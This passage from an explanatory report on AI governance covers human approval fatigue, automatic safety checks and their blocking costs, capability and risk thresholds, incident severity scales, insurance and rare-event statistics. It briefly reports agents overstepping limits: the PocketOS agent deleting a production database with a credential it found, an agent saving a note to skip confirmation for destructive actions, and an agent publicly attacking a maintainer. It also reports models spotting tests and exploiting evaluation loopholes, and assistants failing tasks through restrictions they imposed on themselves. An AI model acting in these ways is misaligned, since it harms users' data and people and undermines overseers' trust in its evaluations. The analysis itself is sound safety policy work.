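Disagreements about a rating matter only when they change whether a company asks for approval. If it asks from R2 upwards, for example, a dispute between R3 and R4 makes no difference. Of the 118 differences, 61 would have changed whether it asks. A company could have people review those 61 tools, use the stricter rating until the reviewers agree, and ignore the rest. Treating an unknown tool as R4 in the meantime, as Waghmare and Sufi do, errs on the safe side.

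### People who approve too readily

Sending an action to a person for approval helps only if that person reads the request. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic checker blocked 89% of them. The testers rejected about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

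The testers might have been more careful on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product. But the product's real users approve 97% of such requests, and many have switched off at least some of them. For the production database in the earlier example, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes would prevent $2,720 of the $20,000 expected loss, and one who catches 5% would prevent $1,000. Either review would still be worth paying $2 for, but most of the expected loss would remain.

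Agents can turn this impatience into a standing rule. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a user who told an agent not to confirm the deletion of a minor scheduled job. The agent saved a note to skip confirmation for destructive or irreversible actions in general. In another example, a note from an earlier chore led an agent to wrongly cancel an appointment in all ten attempts, compared with none without the note.

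Asking people for approval less often is probably the best remedy. Software can handle routine approvals and leave people with a few important ones. Anthropic reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. People also pay more attention to some kinds of request than others, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual actions. Even so, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

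### The cost of blocking

A safety check also does harm when it blocks useful work. *Parallax* (2026) tested a safety system on 50 legitimate actions. The strictest setting blocked 18, and the default setting blocked none. Agents can also be too cautious without any outside check. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, restrictions the assistants imposed on themselves accounted for 18.9% of failures.

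A block is less costly if the agent can recover from it. Claude Code's checker gives the agent a reason and lets it look for a safer method, and it calls in the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The remaining cost can go into the approval rule. An automatic check is worth running when

p × L × d > c + (1 − p) × f × B

where d is the share of mistakes it catches, f is the share of correct actions it wrongly blocks, and B is the cost of each wrong block.

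Suppose a check costs two cents to run, catches 80% of mistakes, and costs $5 in lost time whenever it wrongly blocks a correct action. On the test copy, it prevents 40 cents of expected loss. If it wrongly blocks 0.4% of correct actions, it costs about four cents in total and is worth running. If it blocks 36%, as Parallax did at its strictest, it costs about $1.80, which is more than it saves. On the production database, the same strict check prevents $16,000 of expected loss and is well worth running. A company that uses one setting everywhere will either annoy its developers or leave its most valuable data poorly protected.

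## Rules keyed to capability, risk and actual harm

A company can check which database its agent is about to delete, but regulators and insurers can't check every command, so they need rules that apply to a whole model or company. Four kinds of rule are based on something closer to harm than training compute.

| Rule | Quantity | Who measures it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | What a model can do in tests | Usually the developer | Before release, and again as models change |
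| Risk threshold | Probability and severity of harm | The developer or a regulator | Before a major decision, such as a release |
| Incident reporting | Harm that has happened | The developer or the business using the model | Within days of learning about it |
| Liability and insurance | Losses, actual or expected | Courts and insurers | Courts after the harm, insurers before it |

### Capability thresholds

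A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer should add safeguards or stop. Developers test whether a model has reached it by having the model attempt dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer system. Anthropic published the first company policy based on such thresholds in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have drawn on them.

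The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another threshold applies to models that could replace all of Anthropic's own researchers and engineers at comparable cost (within a factor of five). A model also crosses this second threshold if AI research done by AI seems to have doubled the pace of progress. For example, if a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, a year at double the pace would bring an improvement of about 81-fold.

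Anthropic runs the tests and judges the results. Anthropic says that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to request an outside review of its risk reports since April 2026. The company admits that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe, and accepts that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

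In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider capabilities a better proxy for risk than training compute. A test can reveal that a model is dangerous even if its developer used very little compute to train it. But harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared.

Like the training compute figure, a test result is the same for every action the model takes. The PocketOS deletion needed no rare ability, since almost any coding model can write a 200-character command, so a threshold for weapons expertise doesn't apply to it. One of Anthropic's thresholds depends partly on access. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to act on their own and deceive. A company could therefore cross it by giving an existing model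 more permissions, without any new training. The threshold is for sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely, so it wouldn't cover a lost booking database, but access matters in the same way for smaller harms.

### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. For example, a regulator could prohibit a new model from raising the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a set number of percentage points. The simplest version limits the expected harm, which is the probability times the severity. By that measure, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 1,000 people and a 1 in 10 chance of killing one person both come to 0.1 expected deaths. Many regulators treat these risks differently, with separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many.

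Other industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear regulator considers a plant's yearly risk of killing a given member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those figures, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth.

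No frontier AI company seemed to have a limit of this kind when Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper. The nearest current example is Anthropic's requirement that its risk reports assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as "low", and METR agreed with the rating but did not trust the method behind it. A numerical limit would at least make clear what level of risk they both meant by "low".

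The best argument for risk thresholds is that they address harm directly. A company can measure the risks of hacking and biological weapons in the same units and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. It also has to decide how much risk is acceptable before it sees the estimate, which makes a bad result harder to excuse. But a fixed limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and little data exists to contradict one. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them.

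People also disagree about where to set the limit. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year across industries and countries. The limit also depends on how broadly the regulator defines the risk. US rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Without an overall limit, an AI company could divide one large risk into ten small ones and meet the limit for each.

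Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute as a first filter and capability tests as the main trigger for safeguards. They would use risk estimates to help set the capability thresholds, but wouldn't base any decision on those estimates alone until they become more reliable.

### Severity scales

Incident reporting deals with harm that has already happened, so nobody has to predict it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

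*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes a standard form that the OECD has proposed for all countries. The form has 29 items, seven of them mandatory. Severity is mandatory, and the options are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. The number of deaths and the amount of money lost are optional. Two reports of a "serious incident" could therefore describe very different losses, and a government might not have the figures to add them up.

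MIT FutureTech, a research group, used a more detailed scale when it asked experts how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would do between 2025 and 2030. The scale covers ten types of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
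| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

A loss between $10 billion and $100 billion doesn't fit any level. CrowdStrike's faulty update caused an estimated $5.4 billion in losses, which would be "severe" on this scale but is well above California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

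Putting deaths and dollars on the same scale also implies an exchange rate. At the bottom of the "severe" level, 100 deaths are paired with $100 million, or $1 million per death. At the top, a million deaths are paired with $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at more than $13 million when it assesses safety rules. The scale was presumably meant to provide broad categories for a survey, not to price lives, but legislators who used the same levels in a law would be pricing them. They can partly avoid this by setting separate limits for deaths and money, as California did, though the limits they choose still imply a comparison.

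Banks in the EU already use numerical thresholds to decide whether a computer failure is serious. The criteria include more than 100,000 affected clients, an outage of over 24 hours and a cost above €100,000. A bank can check these figures quickly, without relying on a subjective judgment.

Some harms are hard to count. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested a reporting framework on ten incidents. Two of them, a flood of sexual deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users, reached level 3 of 5 in several categories but level 4 in none, although regulators had treated them as severe. The framework had no way to combine the categories. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates news reports of AI incidents, now has 13 types of harm, including psychological harm and child sexual exploitation. That fills one of the gaps, but the tracker still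 rates each incident separately, so it omits harm that builds up over many small events.

### How well raters agree

A severity scale is a poor legal trigger if two careful people get different answers from it. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and rated ten types of harm for each. Their weighted kappa was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more, at 0.56, on which risk category of the EU AI Act applied.

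Ten incidents is a very small sample. Kappa can also be low when most of the ratings are the same, which may have happened here because few incidents cause ten types of harm. Still, a second study had a similar problem with severity. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders classified 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on which incidents to flag as worst cases.

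The MIT tracker uses a language model to rate incidents. Several models agreed with the experts' final ratings at least as well as the two experts had initially agreed with each other. That comparison favors the models, because the experts discussed their differences before settling on the final ratings, which makes those ratings more stable than one person's first answers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same classification 94% of the time when it rated an incident repeatedly. This consistency helps with spotting trends, but it doesn't show that the ratings are correct, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

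Better definitions and more raters would help. At the AI Incident Database, two annotators classify each incident independently, and others then review their work. That is practical for a database, but a developer with two days to file a report can't wait for a panel, so the legal trigger should depend on facts one person can check.

### Liability and insurance

Under liability law, a court decides how much harm a company has caused and makes it pay. An insurer has to estimate the harm in advance, because its premium must cover the expected loss as well as its costs and profit. If a firm's expected loss from agents' mistakes is $20,000 a year, an insurer might charge $30,000. A separate, tested backup would greatly reduce the expected loss, so the premium should fall. This gives the firm a reason to keep a good backup even if no law requires one.

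Insurers need loss data to do this well, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists insurance pricing among the uses of incident reports. For now, many insurers seem to prefer excluding AI risks to pricing them. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes an industry preparing such exclusions. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". An exclusion also removes the incentive that pricing would give firms to take precautions, since neither a firm with excellent backups nor a reckless one is covered for AI risks.

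In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. So insurance has already fallen short in a dispute where nobody was hurt and no computer system failed.

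Liability has the same limit, because a company can't pay more than it has. A developer worth $2 billion might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $2 million a year. A safety measure that halves the risk for $10 million a year would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the developer only $1 million, so a developer that cared only about its own money wouldn't buy it.

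A government could require developers to carry a minimum amount of insurance and then cover larger losses itself, for a fee based on risk. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four policy measures to build up the insurance market and argues that insurance can speed up the use of AI. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. If a hundred such accidents happen for every catastrophe, courts could add to each one a hundredth of the damages that nobody could collect after the catastrophe. But both the fee and the extra damages require an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, which is the hardest number to get.

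### What the chemical rules count

Regulators base rules directly on hazard in at least one dangerous industry. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program, a plant needs an accident plan if it has more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance in one process. The threshold is 500 pounds for phosgene, 2,500 for chlorine and 10,000 for pure ammonia. The EPA set the thresholds for toxic substances according to how poisonous each one is and how easily it gets into the air. A compute threshold is a little like a single limit on the total weight of chemicals, which would be simpler but would cover a warehouse full of table salt and could miss a small tank of phosgene.

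The EPA could do this because toxicity and volatility are physical properties that scientists can measure in a laboratory, and the results hold for every plant. An inspector can check the quantity by looking at a tank. The plant also has to work out how far a worst-case release would spread and how many people live within that distance.

The same model, and even the same command, can be harmless in a test copy of a system and ruinous in the live one, so a model has no fixed toxicity as a chemical does. A model can also gain dangerous power by accident. The PocketOS agent became able to delete a company's data by opening a file, whereas a plant is unlikely to acquire an extra ton of chlorine unintentionally. And a person misusing a model can try something else when a safety measure stops the first attempt, while chlorine doesn't respond to the safety measures around it.

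The chemical rules and capability thresholds share a weakness, since both cover only listed hazards. In 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. The depot had filed a plan for its ammonia, but ammonium nitrate wasn't on the EPA's list.

The comparison works better for access than for models. Before anything goes wrong, a company can count how many computers a given credential could update, how many patient records it could delete, or how much money it could transfer. A regulator could set a different threshold for each kind of access, such as a lower one for hospital records than for marketing lists. The main AI laws contain no such list of thresholds. Writing one would take a lot of argument about what belongs on it, but an inspector could check the result.

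### Why rare catastrophes resist estimation

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a catastrophe. If the true probability of one is p in each trial, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A thousand trials without a catastrophe show only that the risk per trial is probably below 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a catastrophe. A single catastrophe in n trials raises the upper bound on the risk from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

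A provider that handles a million sessions a day would reach three million trials in three days, but at that volume a risk of one in a million per session means about one catastrophe a day. To have a 99% chance of avoiding any catastrophe for ten years, the provider needs a risk below about 3 in a trillion per session. Demonstrating that by trial alone would take about 1.1 trillion sessions without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years of traffic.

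Past experience gives even weaker bounds on risk when each year counts as one trial. Five years without a catastrophe rule out only an annual risk above about 45%, with 95% confidence.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and representative. Running the same thousand tasks 3,000 times gives three million results, but it may reveal little more than running each task a few times. Trials also aren't independent when agents share information, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in.

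A representative test needs the same permissions, data and attackers as real use, and the model must behave as it would outside the test. The last condition is getting harder to meet. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, three million clean trials provide no evidence about how it behaves with customers.

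Even a good estimate goes out of date when a provider releases a new version, a customer connects a new tool, or someone leaves a powerful credential in a file. The old trials are then only partly relevant, and nobody knows to what extent.

Aircraft makers show that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours by measuring components and combining the results, rather than by testing for three billion hours. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. Three copies of one model don't give the same protection, because they probably fail in the same situations. A narrow credential, a separate backup and a delay before deletion are more likely to fail independently, so a company can estimate the risk of that combination more confidently than it can estimate the model's behaviour.

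Koessler and colleagues suggest something similar for biological attacks, with different assessors estimating each stage, from the idea to the release of the weapon. This makes it harder for anyone to steer the final estimate and shows where assessors disagree. But errors multiply across stages, so if each of five estimates is three times too low, the result is 243 times too low.

### Near misses and delayed harm

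Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so they are a better source of data, but someone has to judge what could have happened. One case Gomez and colleagues used was an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into it in less than three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million API tokens. The actual harm was 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, but could have been 4 or 5 if criminals had found the database first. A law that counts only actual harm would miss this case, just as California's missed the Hugging Face break-in.

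Public health offers a good remedy in the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report any case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people catch it. Gomez and colleagues propose similar automatic triggers for AI systems that help with weapons of mass destruction, for stolen model weights and for loss of control. These events would count even if no harm had followed yet, as in LawAI's proposal for California.

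These triggers also help with delayed harm. A thief may not use a stolen model for years, and a risk assessment that looks twelve months ahead may leave out a biological weapon that takes three years to make. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* analyses MIT data that rate the severity of direct, indirect and inferred harm separately, so researchers can distinguish documented damage from consequences they can only infer. The ratings still depend on what reporters knew when they wrote about the incident.

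Some harm doesn't occur as a distinct incident. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure doesn't show that the chatbot caused any of these signs, but if it made a small share of those people worse, there would be no single event to report. Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers track such rates continuously and raise an alert when one rises above its normal level, as banks do with fraud losses. Regulators can't compare companies until the companies agree on what to count.

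Related incidents also need to be counted together. EU banks must do this for computer failures with the same root cause. If hosting companies did the same, Railway would have treated the two deletions in April 2026 as a pattern, because both customers lost data through the same type of call.

### Missing reports

Developers usually see dangerous behaviour first, and they have the least incentive to report it. Victims may not know that an AI system was involved. Databases built from news stories also favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*).

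The number of reported incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often that use does harm, and how likely people are to report the harm. If reports double while use triples, harm per use has fallen by a third, provided people are as likely to report an incident as before. Few people know whether that likelihood has changed.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to count US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024, with a harm count of two, and 12 for 2025, with a count between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of the 2025 entries were about individual cases or safety tests, so nearly all of that year's total must come from three composite entries, one based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. A company that publishes an honest estimate can therefore look thousands of times worse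 than one that publishes nothing.

This makes voluntary reporting a weak basis for any rule that penalises harm. Mandatory reporting would help, especially if the penalty for concealment exceeds any loss from reporting. Aviation investigators examine near misses without assigning blame, which gives people less reason to hide them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also supports a system for reporting harm after release, on the grounds that no safety policy prevents every bad outcome. Mengesha and colleagues say researchers should sometimes refuse to give an estimate, for instance when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

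### Who caused the harm

Liability and incident reports both require someone to decide whether a particular AI system caused the harm. Lawyers often begin with the "but-for" test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. In the PocketOS case, PocketOS itself, Anthropic, Cursor and Railway all meet the test because any one of them could have prevented the loss, so the test doesn't determine how to divide the loss among them.

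Sometimes investigators can't identify the parties. In another case used by Gomez and colleagues, an AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. Nobody has identified who was running the agent or which model it used.

The OECD form lets a reporter describe an AI system as a direct cause or a contributing factor, and has options for misuse and human error. These categories help people learn from accidents but don't settle who pays for the damage. Koessler and colleagues suggest limiting a risk threshold to direct effects, which would include damage done by criminals using a model but exclude, for example, job losses caused by AI.

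It is more practical to give each party a duty over what it controls. Railway could control how deletion worked, PocketOS could control where it kept its credentials, and Anthropic could train its model not to use credentials it happened to find. Regulators could then check whether each party had met its duty without first assigning each a percentage of the loss.

### A crude count against a disputed estimate

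All these difficulties support using compute thresholds. A regulator can check a FLOP figure against a developer's records, but a company and a regulator could argue about a risk estimate for months. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

A crude measure can work better than a more accurate one if the accurate one is easy to manipulate. If five of 100 new models are dangerous, a compute threshold might select 20 models for testing, including four of the dangerous ones. Honest risk estimates would identify all five, but if the developers of three dangerous models produce estimates just low enough to pass, the risk rule finds only two. The compute rule finds four, though it also tests 16 safe models unnecessarily.

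The numbers are invented, but this seems a good reason to keep a compute filter for models while capability and risk assessments improve. The filter works only because compute is related to capability. As developers get more capability from less compute, it will miss more, and the California experts advise lawmakers to plan to replace the measure itself as well as update the threshold.

The argument is much weaker for individual actions. A token count is as easy to check as a FLOP figure, but deleting a database takes the same number of tokens whether the database is worthless or irreplaceable. An agent's access can be almost as easy to count, and it is far more closely related to the damage the agent could do.

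Companies would try to get around limits on access too. If a rule applied to any credential that could delete more than 100,000 records, a company could split one credential into several that could each delete only 90,000. Unlike splitting a training budget to avoid a compute threshold, which makes nobody safer, this would limit what a single mistaken command could delete, unless the company gave all the new credentials to the same agent.
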